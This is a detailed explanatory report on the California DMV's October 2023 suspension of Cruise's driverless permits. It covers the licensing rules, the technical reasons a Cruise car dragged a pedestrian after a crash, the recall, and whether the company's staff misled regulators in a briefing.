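# California's Suspension of Cruise's Driverless Permits, October 2023

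## The permits, the regulators and the two suspension orders

Cruise was a San Francisco company that developed self-driving cars and ran them as taxis. It began in 2013, and General Motors acquired it in 2016, according to Inside Autonomous Vehicles' *California DMV OKs Cruise and Waymo for Autonomous Taxis*. On October 24, 2023, the California Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV), which licenses autonomous vehicles for the state's public roads, suspended the two permits that let Cruise run cars in California with nobody behind the wheel. Its stated reasons were that it considered the cars unsafe after a crash three weeks earlier and that Cruise had failed to disclose part of what the car did in that crash.

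The crash happened at about 9:30 p.m. on October 2, 2023, near Fifth and Market Streets in San Francisco. Another vehicle hit a pedestrian in a crosswalk, and she fell into the path of a driverless Cruise car. According to the California DMV's *Order of Suspension* (2023), the Cruise car braked hard but struck her and ran over her before stopping completely. The car then began to pull over with her still underneath, travelling about 20 feet at up to 7 mph before its final stop. Both suspension orders are based on this second movement, the pullover maneuver.

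### Who licensed what

A company that wanted to run a robotaxi service in California needed permission from two state agencies, the DMV to put the vehicles on the road and the California Public Utilities Commission (CPUC) to carry passengers in them. The rules described here are those of October 2023. California has since adopted new ones, which require companies to move in sequence from testing with a driver to driverless testing to deployment, according to Inside Global Tech.

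The California DMV issued three kinds of permit, and its *Testing of Autonomous Vehicles* (2020) lists the conditions for each. The permit for testing with a safety driver required an employee or contractor to sit in the driver's seat, watch the road and be able to take over. The driverless testing permit allowed the company to remove that person. To get it, the company had to certify that the car could operate without a driver inside, that the company would continuously monitor a communication link between the car and a remote operator, and that the company had told local authorities where and when it would test. Under either testing permit, the company could carry members of the public but could not charge them.

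The deployment permit was the commercial one. To get it, a company had to certify that it had tested its vehicles and was satisfied that they were safe for public roads. It also had to describe how a car would stop safely if its technology failed, including by moving out of the travel lanes where practicable. The rules contained nothing specific about a person trapped under the car. Cruise received its deployment permit in September 2021, on the same day as Waymo, the self-driving company owned by Google's parent, Alphabet.

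The type of permit also affected what a company had to report. A company operating under either testing permit had ten days to report a collision that caused injury or property damage. Deployment permits carried no such duty, as San Francisco's transport agency, the SFMTA, noted in a summary of the state's rules. The car in the October 2 crash was running under the deployment permit, so the DMV's regulations did not require Cruise to file a collision report with the DMV. This made the company's meeting with DMV officials the day after the crash more important.

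The CPUC's authority came from its older role regulating charter-party carriers, which are companies that carry passengers for hire. It required robotaxi operators to submit a Passenger Safety Plan that explained such things as how riders would identify their car, reach the company during a trip and get help in an emergency, but it did not judge the driving itself. In the June 2023 agenda version of the CPUC's *Resolution TL-19145* (2023), the commission's staff declined to cap the size of Cruise's fleet because the DMV had authority over whether the vehicles were technically able to operate safely. A company needed an active DMV deployment permit to take part in the CPUC's deployment program, and if the DMV suspended that permit, the company's participation stopped automatically.

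The city of San Francisco had no power to grant or deny driverless permits. It could enforce traffic law and object in state proceedings, and it objected often.

### The expansion and the fleet cut

The CPUC's *Resolution TL-19137* (2022), adopted that June, allowed Cruise to charge for driverless rides on selected San Francisco streets between 10 p.m. and 6 a.m. It was the state's first paid driverless service, and Cruise had proposed running it with up to 30 cars. In December 2022 Cruise asked for permission to charge for rides across the whole city at any hour.

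San Francisco opposed the request. City agencies counted 92 separate unplanned stops by autonomous vehicles reported through 911 calls between May 29 and December 31, 2022, most involving Cruise cars. They also described cars that blocked a fire vehicle on its way to an emergency and ran over a fire hose. CPUC staff called such incidents concerning but treated the city's evidence as anecdotal. The city had also calculated that Cruise's injury crash rate was much higher than that of human drivers. Staff rejected the comparison because it extrapolated from about 790,000 miles of driving and used a national average without adjusting for road type. The objection was fair, but it also gave reason to doubt that anyone could yet show the cars were safer than human drivers. On the day of the vote, CPUC Commissioner John Reynolds conceded that the data to judge this did not exist.

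The commission approved the expansion on August 10, 2023, by a vote of 3 to 1 (Davis Wright Tremaine, *Waymo and Cruise Receive CPUC Authorizations to Collect Fares*, 2023). According to the CPUC (2023), Cruise could already carry passengers without a safety driver anywhere in the city at any hour, provided it did not charge them. The approval added only the right to collect fares for all of those rides.

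One week later, on the night of August 17, a Cruise car and a fire truck collided at an intersection, injuring the Cruise car's passenger. KQED's *Cruise Robotaxi Fleet Will Be Halved After 2 Crashes in San Francisco* reports that the Cruise car had entered on a green light and was hit by the fire truck, which was answering a call. The DMV responded the next day, and Cruise agreed to run no more than 50 cars by day and 150 at night during the DMV's investigation, down from about 100 and 300 by the California Globe's figures. Hull (2023) reported that the DMV ordered the cut, but the DMV said it had "requested" it, in a statement that appears in Fox Business' *California DMV requests Cruise to halve driverless car fleet*. The difference matters legally because the DMV had not yet used its power to suspend, and both of Cruise's driverless permits stayed in force.

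### The power to suspend

The DMV issued two orders on October 24, one for each driverless permit. Both cite violations "pursuant to" Vehicle Code section 38750(d)(3). According to the California Vehicle Code's *Section 38750* (2019), that paragraph authorizes the DMV to adopt further regulations for the safe operation of autonomous vehicles, including rules for suspending or revoking approvals. The citation is slightly misleading because a company cannot violate that paragraph itself. The Legislature amended section 38750 in 2021 through Senate Bill No. 500, but that bill concerned zero-emission vehicles.

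The grounds for suspension are in two sections of title 13 of the California Code of Regulations. Section 228.20, *Suspension or Revocation of Permit*, governs deployment permits, and section 227.42, *Suspension or Revocation of Autonomous Vehicle Testing Permit*, governs testing permits. The DMV adopted the wording of both in 2018 and had not changed it by 2023.

The DMV ordinarily had to give 30 days' written notice before suspending a deployment permit and 15 days' notice for a testing permit. But under section 228.20(b) it "may" suspend a deployment permit immediately if any of six conditions holds, and under section 227.42(c) it "shall" immediately suspend or revoke a testing permit if the company is engaging in a practice that makes immediate suspension necessary for the safety of people on the road. The DMV therefore had discretion over whether to suspend the deployment permit immediately,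 but it had to act against the driverless testing permit once it had concluded that safety required immediate action.

### Two facts and four grounds

The DMV listed the same facts in both orders and relied mainly on two of them: the car moved with the pedestrian underneath it, and Cruise did not disclose that movement when its representatives met the DMV on October 3. In each order, the DMV applied a different rule to each fact.

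| | Deployment order | Driverless testing order |
|---|---|---|
| The pullover maneuver | 228.20(b)(6): vehicles not safe for the public's operation | 227.42(c): a practice requiring immediate suspension for safety |
| The failure to disclose it | 228.20(b)(3): misrepresentation of safety information | 227.42(b)(5): an act or omission that makes testing an unreasonable risk |

Under the deployment rule, a suspension on safety grounds requires the DMV to determine, based on the vehicles' performance, that they "are not safe". The DMV's reasoning was more tentative. It wrote that the maneuver increased the risk of further injury and "may have caused" some, and that Cruise's vehicles "may lack the ability" to respond safely when a crash involves a pedestrian. It cited no other crash and no data about the rest of the fleet. A defender of the order could reply that this was an emergency power,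 that the failure was grave, and that a regulator should not have to wait for a second victim before acting. The rule does leave the determination to the department. Still, the published reasoning better supports a serious suspicion that the cars were unsafe than a finding that they were.

The California DMV (2023) also suspended the driverless testing permit, though it acknowledged that no test car was involved on October 2. It reasoned that the deployed car's behavior "raises concerns" that cars under the testing permit had the same weakness, and that operating them posed an unreasonable risk until the department could determine whether they were safe. This inference is strong if both sets of cars ran the same driving software, but the DMV did not state that they did. The word "practice" also suggests something repeated, while the order describes a single event. The rule fits most naturally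 if the practice is the continued operation of driverless test cars.

The DMV gave Cruise's conduct on disclosure a different legal label in each order. It used the word "misrepresented" only in the deployment order, where it relied on the rule for a company that has "misrepresented any information related to safety of the autonomous technology of its vehicles". In the testing order, it described the same conduct as an omission that hindered its ability to evaluate the cars. Press accounts tended to miss this distinction. *California Suspends GM’s Cruise Robotaxis Citing Safety Risks* (Dnistran, 2023) reported the misrepresentation and the suspension of both permits in one sentence, as if the finding supported both. The distinction was easy to miss because the *DMV Statement on Cruise LLC Suspension* (California DMV, 2023) listed all four grounds together.

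The better reading of the misrepresentation ground in section 228.20(b)(3) is that the DMV did not have to show that Cruise meant to mislead it. The provision contains no word such as "knowingly" or "intentionally". Another section of the same article, on advertising a vehicle as autonomous, refers to what "is known, or by the exercise of reasonable care should be known", so the drafters evidently could write a mental element into a rule when they wanted one.

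A harder problem for the DMV is that a misrepresentation is normally something a person says or shows, while the order describes something Cruise left out. An omission can amount to misrepresentation when somebody presents part of a story as the whole. The DMV's case seems to be of this kind. The DMV wrote that the video it saw on October 3 ended at the car's first stop, and that it learned of the later movement only from another government agency. What Cruise's staff played and said at the meeting that day is in dispute. The testing rule avoids the problem because it expressly covers omissions, but unlike the misrepresentation rule, it requires a finding that the omission made testing an unreasonable risk to the public.

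### Suspension, revocation and the right to a hearing

A suspension takes a permit out of force until the DMV lifts it, while a revocation cancels the permit. The difference is smaller in practice because section 228.20(c) allows the DMV to withdraw a revocation, as well as lift a suspension, once the company has corrected the deficiencies behind it. Neither has a fixed length. The DMV said publicly that there was "no set time for a suspension" and that it would not reinstate Cruise's permits until the company had met the agency's requirements.

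Cruise could contest both orders, on different timetables. For the deployment permit, it had five days from receipt to request a hearing, which the DMV then had to hold within 21 days of the request. If Cruise received the order on October 24, it had until October 29 to ask, and the latest possible hearing date was November 19. The director of the DMV, or an officer chosen from the department's staff, would preside. Under the California Code of Regulations' *Administrative Procedures for a Suspension or Revocation of Permit*, the company had to show why the suspension should not continue, and the department could then end or maintain it. For the driverless testing permit, Cruise had 60 days to demand a hearing. Neither request would have paused the suspension, so Cruise's driverless cars had to stay off California's roads while it contested the orders.

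Cruise could continue testing with a safety driver because it held a separate permit for that, which the DMV did not suspend. The DMV did not explain this choice in its statement, but its concern was with how the cars behaved when no human could intervene. Section 227.46 of the regulations requires a company with either kind of testing permit under suspension to "cease all testing of autonomous vehicles on public roads". Read literally, that would have stopped Cruise's safety-driver testing too, but the DMV evidently read it more narrowly and ordered Cruise to stop only its driverless test cars.

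The DMV had also suspended the driverless testing permit of Pony.ai, a company that operates in the United States and China, on November 19, 2021, after one of its cars hit a road divider and a traffic sign in Fremont. No one was injured, no other vehicle was involved, and the DMV left the company's safety-driver permit in place. Jin and Goh (2021) reported in *California Halts Pony.Ai’s Driverless Testing Permit After Accident* that this was the first such suspension. It showed that the DMV would suspend a permit over a single crash much less serious than Cruise's, though in its statement the DMV did not accuse Pony.ai of withholding information. In May 2022 the DMV revoked Pony.ai's safety-driver permit as well, because of the safety drivers' driving records, as Wessling (2022) explained in *California DMV suspends another Pony.ai test permit*. By October 2026 Pony.ai was back on the California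 DMV (2026) list of companies permitted to test with a safety driver.

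## Why the car moved with a pedestrian underneath it

The DMV's safety reason for the suspension concerned what the Cruise car did after it hit the pedestrian. Judging that reason requires knowing why the car moved again and whether other Cruise cars would have done the same.

The most detailed account comes from Exponent, an engineering firm that Cruise hired to find the technical cause. Cruise (2024) released Exponent's December 2023 report as an appendix to the law firm Quinn Emanuel's review of the company's dealings with regulators. Exponent inspected the car and examined its recordings frame by frame, but it relied on Cruise for data and documents and warned that it could not guarantee their accuracy or completeness. It did not have time to evaluate every relevant part of the software, and the public version of the report is heavily redacted, including in the passages on how the software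 responds to a collision. The report's findings against Cruise are therefore more persuasive than those in its favor.

Philip Koopman, an engineer at Carnegie Mellon University, reached a harsher view in *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash* (2024). He had no outside funding but worked from the same two reports, so his assessment still depends on Cruise's data.

### The crash, second by second

Exponent timed events in seconds from the moment the car's front bumper touched the pedestrian, so negative times in the table are before contact. Koopman read the first two speeds from Exponent's graph.

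| Seconds | Event | Cruise car's speed |
|---|---|---|
| −7.9 | The pedestrian enters the crosswalk on the far side of the intersection | about 5.5 mph |
| −5.3 | She leaves the Cruise car's lane | about 13.5 mph |
| −4.7 | She stops in the next lane, in front of a Nissan | about 15 mph |
| −2.9 | The Nissan hits her | 17.6 mph |
| −1.17 | She separates from the Nissan | 17.9 mph |
| −0.78 | She lands in the Cruise car's lane | 18.4 mph |
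| −0.25 | The software commands braking and steering | 19.1 mph |
| 0 | The Cruise car hits her | 18.6 mph |
| +0.23 | Its left front wheel runs over her | slowing |
| +1.78 | The car stops for less than a tenth of a second | 0 |
| +1.83 | The car moves again, dragging her about 20 feet | up to 7.7 mph |
| +5.8 | A wheel-speed discrepancy triggers a stop | slowing |
| +8.8 | The car comes to its final rest | 0 |

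The two vehicles had been waiting side by side at a red light, with the Cruise car on the right. When the light turned green, both accelerated toward the far crosswalk. The pedestrian then entered the crosswalk against a "Do Not Walk" signal. The Cruise software had been tracking her for about 30 seconds. It correctly predicted that she would clear the car's lane in time, and the car kept accelerating.

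She then stopped in the Nissan's lane, where oncoming traffic blocked her way. At about this point, the paths the software predicted for her and the Nissan were consistent with a collision. Exponent found that the software checked those paths for conflicts with the Cruise car's route, but not with each other. It therefore did not allow for a collision in the next lane throwing someone into the Cruise car's lane. Exponent called this lack of anticipation a contributing factor.

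The Nissan, whose driver did not brake, hit her at 21.7 mph and carried her on its hood and roof before she fell into the right-hand lane. The Cruise software had begun to track her only intermittently, and it last classified her correctly as a pedestrian 0.3 seconds before impact. The Cruise car braked because its sensors detected something in the space ahead. It had slowed by only half a mile per hour when it reached her, so the "hard-braking maneuver" in the DMV's order happened almost entirely after contact.

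Koopman also faulted the car's earlier driving. It sped up by about 8 mph during the 2.6 seconds the pedestrian was crossing its lane, which he considered inconsistent with California's rule for drivers approaching someone in a crosswalk. The rule requires a driver to slow down "or take any other action" necessary for the pedestrian's safety, so it is less strict than his reading suggests. Still, the extra speed left less time to respond when something went wrong.

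### Whether the car could have avoided her

Exponent calculated that the car had to start braking no later than 0.78 seconds before impact to avoid touching the pedestrian. That was the moment she landed in its lane, 21.5 feet ahead.

At 18.4 mph the car covered about 27 feet per second, and Exponent estimated that it needed 1.1 to 1.2 seconds of braking to stop. By a rough calculation, it would have travelled about 15 or 16 feet in that time, because a car that slows evenly covers half the distance it would have covered at its starting speed. That left about 6 feet for the delay before the brakes took hold. The software commanded braking 0.53 seconds after the deadline, when the gap was about 7 feet. Exponent noted that braking somewhat earlier might have made the impact less severe, but did not calculate by how much.

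A human driver would also have needed time to react. Exponent estimated this at 1.1 to 1.6 seconds for an expected hazard, so a driver who responded only when the pedestrian landed in the lane would have hit her before starting to brake.

A driver who saw the Nissan hit the pedestrian would have had more time, 2.9 seconds. Exponent used a reaction time of 2.0 to 3.0 seconds for an unexpected hazard at night, added the same braking time, and concluded that a reasonable driver would probably still have hit her. Adding the two times overstates what the driver needed, because a braking car takes longer to reach the pedestrian than one that holds its speed. By Exponent's deadline, the driver had to start braking within about 2.1 seconds of the Nissan's impact. The quickest drivers in Exponent's range could just have done so, but most could not.

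Exponent was less convincing about the software. It wrote that the collision "may not have been avoidable" even if the automated driving system had reacted to the Nissan's impact. But Exponent allowed the system the same 2.1 seconds to respond, and a computer should not need as long as a surprised human. A redacted passage may explain the discrepancy. Koopman concluded that stopping in time was physically possible. He also objected that Exponent sometimes judged the car as a capable machine and sometimes excused it by what a human could have managed.

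This dispute matters for judging Cruise's claim that its cars drove more safely than people, but much less for the suspension. The DMV could accept that the first collision was unavoidable and still object to the car moving again with the pedestrian underneath it.

### Why it moved again

When the Cruise software detected a collision, it estimated how severe the collision was and selected a response. According to Exponent, it took into account what kind of object the car had hit and whether the contact was at the front, rear or side. Depending on the collision, the car would either make an emergency stop and stay where it was or perform an "outermost lane stop", pulling over to get out of traffic. The pullover was meant to bring the car to a minimal risk condition, the low-risk state that an autonomous vehicle must enter when it cannot continue normally.

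The software located the impact using object tracking from just before contact, which depended on lidar, a sensor technology that measures distance with laser light. The pedestrian was lying so close to the front of the car that its lidar sensors could detect only one leg, which was bent up and out toward the next lane. The tracking therefore placed her at the side of the car, so the software recorded a side impact and selected the pullover. Exponent identified this as the root cause of the second movement.

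Exponent attributes the pullover to the software having the wrong location for what the car hit. The software also failed to classify the pedestrian consistently as a person, but that did not cause the pullover. Its collision response treated every object that was not a vehicle as a person, so it should have been just as cautious with an unidentified object. Jeff Bleich, Cruise's chief legal officer, however, wrote to a colleague on October 24 that the DMV's main concern was that the car had not distinguished between a person and another object underneath it.

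The car had stopped in the outermost lane, where the pullover was supposed to take it. But a second error, a mislabeled lane edge in the software's map, kept the software from accepting that position as a suitable stopping place. With a correct map, the car might have stayed where it was, even though the software had mistaken the collision for a side impact. Koopman argued that map errors are inevitable and that a system that moves a car after a collision has to tolerate them.

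The car paused for about a twentieth of a second. Cruise's remote assistance staff in Arizona connected to it only after it had started moving again. Koopman thought the software had enough information to determine that the car had probably struck a person and lost track of her, and that it should have waited for a human to authorize any further movement. He also thought a safety driver in the car would probably have prevented the dragging, which supports the DMV's decision to let Cruise continue testing with safety drivers.

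The car's wide-angle left camera captured the pedestrian's feet and lower legs throughout. Exponent found that the software briefly detected them while she was under the car but neither classified nor tracked them. Her body resisted the car's movement, and the left rear wheel rotated differently from the others. The software never recognized that a person was under the car, but it treated the discrepancy as a malfunction and put the car into a degraded state, which brought it to a halt three seconds later. Otherwise, the car could have continued for up to 100 feet while searching for a place to pull over.

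On this part of the crash, Exponent concluded that an alert and attentive driver would have known there had been an impact and "would not have continued driving without further investigating the situation". This is the strongest evidence for the DMV's objection to the pullover maneuver, because the adverse finding came from Cruise's own consultant.

### From one car to the whole fleet

The DMV inferred a general weakness from one severe failure when it suspended Cruise's permits, so its case depended on whether the same thing could happen with other Cruise vehicles. It did not yet have a technical explanation. With its order, it sent Cruise a list of questions to answer before reinstatement, including requests for a root cause analysis and for Cruise's full analysis of whether the second movement was an unreasonable risk to safety.

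Cruise had two main arguments against that inference, the first of which was its record. In a blog post on October 24, Cruise said this was the first pedestrian injury involving one of its cars in more than five million miles, and Quinn Emanuel cited the post without challenging it. The claim is hard to reconcile with Cruise's own reports to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US federal agency responsible for vehicle defects and recalls. NHTSA's *ODI Resume* (2023), a summary written when the agency opened an investigation on October 16, lists two reports from Cruise of crashes that injured pedestrians. The other crash was on August 26, when a pedestrian stepped off a curb in front of a Cruise car and was less severely injured.

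Even an accurate count would not have settled the matter, because the defect in the collision response could appear only after certain rare collisions. Millions of uneventful miles did little to test for it.

The other argument was that the crash was a freak event. On the afternoon of October 3, Cruise's safety and engineering teams asked senior leaders whether to ground the fleet until they could develop a "hot fix", a quick change to help the cars detect pedestrians, including those underneath them. Kyle Vogt, the chief executive, and Gil West, the chief operating officer, decided that a shutdown was not justified given the cars' overall safety record. Vogt reportedly called the crash an "edge case", an engineering term for a situation at the limits of what a system is likely to encounter.

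He was right that the sequence was unusual, but the software could also fail this way without a hit-and-run driver if the car hit someone low on the ground in front of it, such as a person who had tripped. The engineers' question does not prove that the fleet was unsafe, but it shows that people with access to the crash data took that possibility seriously three weeks before the DMV acted. Koopman argued that Cruise should have taken the fleet out of service at that point.

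The absence of a malfunction also supports the DMV's position. Exponent found no hardware failure or software fault that could have contributed to the crash. Since the equipment worked as built, another car with the same software could be expected to respond the same way to the same inputs, whereas a broken sensor might have caused the pullover in only one vehicle. The map error weakens this reasoning slightly because it may have been specific to that street.

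### The recall and the federal investigation

In its *Part 573 Safety Recall Report* (2023), which NHTSA published in November, Cruise recalled the collision detection software in 950 driverless systems and estimated that all of them had the defect. The DMV did not have this admission that the defect was present across Cruise's driverless software when it suspended the permits.

Cruise's *Equipment Recall Report* (2023), in the fuller version dated November 2, assesses how dangerous the defect was. It estimates that a collision with a risk of serious injury could recur once every 10 million to 100 million miles. Cruise based this estimate on simulations and a three-week review of past driving data. It finished the review on October 23, the day before the suspension, but reached the estimate only on October 26, when it paused its driverless cars nationwide.

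One crash cannot narrow this wide range much. If such events happened at random once every 10 million miles, the chance of at least one in the first five million miles would be about 39 percent. If they happened once every 100 million miles, it would be about 5 percent. The early crash is therefore more consistent with the pessimistic end of the range, but it does not rule out the optimistic end.

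How often such collisions happen also depends on how many miles the fleet drives. A fleet covering 50 million miles a year could expect between one every two years and five a year. Vogt's description of the event as "rare" was reasonable for a single journey, but much less reassuring for a company that planned to expand. The estimate comes from Cruise and covers only this defect.

Cruise's remedy was a software update to the collision detection system. Cruise said a car with the update "would have remained stationary" on October 2. It had already installed the update on its test cars with safety drivers and promised to install it on the driverless fleet before resuming service. The update addressed the pullover, which was the DMV's central safety concern. Neither version of the recall report mentions the map error or any change that would make the car brake earlier.

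NHTSA's investigation was broader than the recall. The agency opened it after four incidents, the two injury crashes and two others it found in online videos, to determine whether Cruise cars exercised appropriate caution around pedestrians. Four incidents justified an inquiry but were too few to support a conclusion about the fleet. In *Information Request ID PE23018-02* (2023), sent on November 27, NHTSA also asked how the cars behaved after collisions, whether they could identify a pedestrian who had fallen, and how they dealt with nearby objects outside a sensor's view. The request covered every vehicle with an automated driving system that Cruise had operated in the United States.

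NHTSA closed its investigation on January 14, 2025, because the recall was meant to address the post-collision defect and Cruise's software was no longer operating on public roads. According to NHTSA's *ODI Resume* (2025), Cruise had identified 1,113 reports involving a pedestrian conflict, which NHTSA had defined broadly enough to include perceived near misses. Five involved a collision with a pedestrian, and three of those caused an injury. In all five, the Cruise car had tried to avoid the collision. These figures do not show that the fleet regularly hit people, but they also do not establish that the cars were safe, and NHTSA made no finding that they were.

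## What Cruise told the DMV, and whether it misrepresented the crash

The DMV's other reason for the suspension concerned a briefing that Cruise gave at 11:30 a.m. on October 3, 2023, fourteen hours after the crash. The misrepresentation rule does not mention intent, so this ground depends mainly on what DMV officials saw and heard that morning. Whether Cruise meant to mislead them is a separate question that mattered more once federal prosecutors took up the case.

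Most of the evidence comes from Quinn Emanuel's review, which Cruise released in January 2024. The firm examined more than 205,000 documents and interviewed 88 current and former Cruise employees and contractors. It interviewed no regulators, so the DMV's side comes from the suspension orders and from what Cruise's staff remembered or wrote down.

### What Cruise knew before the briefing

Within minutes of the crash, the car sent Cruise a 14-second recording that ended before the pullover maneuver. It showed that the Nissan had hit the pedestrian first. Early news coverage left the Nissan out, and Cruise's leaders spent much of the night trying to correct that.

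There was already evidence of the dragging. A contractor at the scene photographed a trail of blood, and the pictures were in an internal database by 2:23 a.m. The Full Video, a 45-second recording from nine cameras that included the pullover, was ready at 2:14 a.m., but Cruise's system did not alert anyone until the rest of the car's data had uploaded.

At 3:45 a.m., Cruise's director of systems integrity, working from remote assistance data, wrote in a Slack channel with 77 employees that the car had stopped and then driven forward another one or two car lengths. When a colleague asked whether the pedestrian was under the car as it moved, he replied, "I believe so."

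The director's finding came up at a 6:00 a.m. crisis management meeting that more than 100 people joined. During the meeting, West, the chief operating officer, passed it on to six other senior leaders, including Vogt. A link to the Full Video appeared in the Slack channel at 6:28. At 6:45 the senior leadership team discussed the dragging and decided not to add it to the company's press statement.

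At least two of the Cruise employees who met the DMV knew about the dragging, though this does not prove that all of them did. Bleich, the chief legal officer, sat with the DMV's director, Steve Gordon, in Cruise's offices during the briefing, and later said he was still unaware of the dragging when he left. The two who knew were the director of systems integrity, who was there to present the video, and a deputy general counsel, who had joined him two hours earlier to prepare for a briefing of NHTSA. Notes from that preparation show that she called the second movement the "biggest issue candidly" and said Cruise would have to explain it, but the talking points for the DMV left it out.

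### A briefing in place of a written report

Cruise did not file the DMV's collision form, which has space for a narrative, because it believed the deployment permit exempted the car. It filed a different form, which asked only for insurance information. At 8:28 a.m., David Estrada, Cruise's senior vice president of government affairs, emailed Gordon a summary that did not mention the pullover.

Cruise planned to give a short overview at the briefing, play the Full Video and wait for questions. Its staff described this as letting the video "speak for itself", and they used the same approach with every agency that day. The approach required a working internet connection and officials who would notice a few seconds of movement in a recording with nine camera views.

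The NHTSA briefing began at 10:30 a.m. The director of systems integrity was sharing his screen from home, and connection problems kept freezing the video or blacking it out. At least two participants also recalled that he once paused the video after the impact to take questions and never restarted it. Either he or an NHTSA official remarked that the last thing anyone would want to do was move the car with a pedestrian underneath. The remark probably referred to the rescue, but no one from Cruise added that the car had moved with the pedestrian under it.

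The approach worked only in Cruise's 3:30 p.m. meeting with San Francisco's transport agency, police and fire departments. The video played without trouble, as many as half a dozen times. An official asked whether the car was moving with the woman underneath it, and Cruise's staff said yes. Two of the Cruise employees present were seeing the recording for the first time, and one called the movement "very obvious".

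### From the DMV's request to the suspension

On October 10 the DMV asked Cruise for a full video with all nine camera views, running from a minute before the impact until police told Cruise's remote assistant to disable the car. It wanted the file by the next day. Cruise instead asked to show the video before uploading it, and the two sides met on October 13.

Cruise then showed the DMV a nine-minute video, in two parts, from six cameras. Its length was closer to what the DMV had requested than the Full Video's was, and it included the pullover. But it left out footage from the low front cameras that showed the impact and the pullover most clearly. Cruise's staff had cited technical problems producing a longer nine-camera version. DMV officials were suspicious, and one thought the video had skipped something. They asked for the 45-second recording, which Cruise uploaded at 12:19 p.m. that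 day.

| Version | What it showed | Use |
|---|---|---|
| 14 seconds | The collisions, but not the pullover | Given to police on the night of the crash |
| 21 seconds | A slowed-down version, ending at about the moment the Cruise car reached the pedestrian | Shown to reporters |
| 4 seconds | Only the Nissan hitting her | Proposed for regulators, apparently never shown |
| 12 seconds | The Nissan's impact and her landing in front of the Cruise car | Linked in the agenda for the DMV briefing |
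| 45 seconds (Full Video) | The whole crash, including the pullover | Sent to NHTSA on October 3 and to the DMV on October 13 |
| Nine minutes | The crash and the emergency response, from six cameras | Shown to the DMV on October 13 |

At an October 16 meeting about other matters, officials from the DMV and the California Highway Patrol, who had also attended the first briefing, confronted Cruise and said it had not shown them the Full Video on October 3. One DMV official said Cruise had "misled" them. A Highway Patrol official said the company had an "affirmative duty" to tell them things they had not asked about.

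Cruise's managers thought they had repaired the relationship in phone calls that evening. But on October 23, a political consultant warned them that the DMV was considering revoking the permits. Estrada and then Vogt called Gordon to argue against it. They asked for a delay, and Vogt acknowledged that the car's second movement should have received more attention. The DMV sent the suspension order at 10:28 a.m. on October 24.

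### Whether the DMV saw the Full Video

The California DMV said the footage it was shown ended at the car's first stop. Most of the Cruise attendees who remembered which video their colleague played said it was the Full Video, and several believed the DMV had seen all of it at least once. One attendee agreed with the DMV. Cruise's security staff found the Full Video and other versions on the presenter's computer but could not determine which one he had played. He checked his media player himself and said the Full Video was the only file in its history, though he could not remember whether he had used that player or a web browser.

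The 12-second clip linked in the agenda does not match the DMV's own account, although the link looks damaging. The clip ended before the Cruise car hit the pedestrian, whereas the DMV described footage that continued until the car had stopped. The 14-second recording would match better. So would the Full Video if it had frozen or if the presenter had paused it, as he reportedly did with NHTSA an hour earlier.

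According to Cruise's staff, when the six-camera video appeared on October 13, a DMV official objected that "this is not the video we saw" and asked for the nine-camera view. This is some evidence for Cruise, since it suggests that the DMV remembered a recording in that format. But the 14-second and 12-second versions also had nine camera views, so the remark does not show that the DMV had seen the longer one, or that the recording had played to the end. Quinn Emanuel also learned of the remark only through Cruise's employees.

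A message from October 16 supports Cruise slightly better. A Cruise government affairs manager wrote to colleagues that a DMV official now believed Cruise had shown the same video on October 3. According to the manager, however, the official said the DMV had missed the second movement because Cruise did not go over the end of the video in detail. This too is Cruise's version of a conversation, but the manager wrote it down the same evening, before the suspension gave anyone a reason to prepare a defense.

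Quinn Emanuel concluded that Cruise had probably played, or tried to play, the Full Video, and that connection problems had very likely kept the DMV from seeing the pullover. This is the most plausible reading, because the presenter apologized to a colleague for "bandwidth issues" just after the meeting, and the city officials' reaction that afternoon suggests that people who saw the ending clearly noticed the pullover. Some Cruise attendees suggested instead that shocked officials had looked away, which could explain why one or two people missed it but is less convincing for a group of eight who watched the video more than once.

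If the Full Video played through and the officials missed the ending, the misrepresentation ground is weak, because Cruise had shown them what happened. If the video did not display properly, Cruise gave the DMV a partial account as though it were complete, and the presenter had reason to know that.

### What Cruise did not say

Cruise conceded that nobody told the DMV in words that the car had dragged the pedestrian. Three people recalled a brief mention that the car had reached a "minimal risk condition", but the phrase does not appear in a manager's notes from the meeting. Even if somebody said it, the DMV would have learned only that the car had tried to stop safely.

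Cruise also had several chances to correct the omission. Soon after the briefing, its deputy general counsel wrote to a colleague that her bigger concern was that no regulator had realized the car moved after running over the pedestrian. Between noon and 1:00 p.m., engineers presented a chart of the second movement to Cruise's crisis team and then to its senior leaders. Nobody called the DMV back, and Cruise sent it nothing that showed the movement until ten days later, after the DMV had asked.

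### Whether Cruise meant to mislead

Quinn Emanuel blamed poor leadership, bad judgment and an "us versus them" attitude toward regulators, but found that the evidence reviewed so far did not establish an intent to mislead them. It argued mainly that Cruise could hardly have expected to keep the DMV from finding out about the dragging, because it uploaded the Full Video to NHTSA at 1:40 p.m. on October 3 and discussed the dragging openly with city officials two hours later. The DMV did learn of the movement from another agency. Messages from before the NHTSA briefing also show staff choosing the longer recording so that nobody could accuse them of "hiding the ball".

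This is a good argument that Cruise did not plan to hide the dragging from all regulators, but a weaker one that it did not plan to hide it from the DMV. NHTSA had asked for a video that morning and sent a link for uploading it, while the DMV did not ask until a week later. City officials learned of the dragging because they spotted it themselves. These events are also consistent with Cruise answering questions truthfully but preferring not to be asked.

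Two interviewees gave secondhand evidence of that preference. One recalled hearing that a Cruise employee at the DMV briefing had said "we're kind of lucky they didn't ask", and another had heard that the same employee said "we dodged a bullet". Quinn Emanuel accepted that two senior employees may have felt relief, but reasoned that this did not show an intent to deceive "in the first instance". That is true of the plan for the briefing, but people at Cruise may still have realized later that the DMV had a false picture and chosen not to correct it. The deputy general counsel's message suggests that at least one of them recognized the problem within the hour.

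The firm's independence was also limited. Its clients were Cruise and General Motors jointly, and Cruise had a strong interest in the result. On the day of the suspension, Bleich had recommended an outside review because he thought nobody would trust the word of Cruise's employees. Some witnesses were unavailable, including four contractors who had been at the scene and two remote assistance operators. Cruise had laid off about a quarter of its staff in December, and some of them declined to talk. The firm was still reviewing documents when it published. The inquiry also heard only one side, so its finding on intent is best read as a failure to find proof.

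In *On Cruise's Crash (and Quinn's Report)*, the law professor Bryant Walker Smith pointed out that the firm quoted Cruise's internal discussions at length but none of General Motors', even though it said General Motors had pressed for a fuller account to NHTSA. He also criticized the heavy redactions in Exponent's technical analysis.

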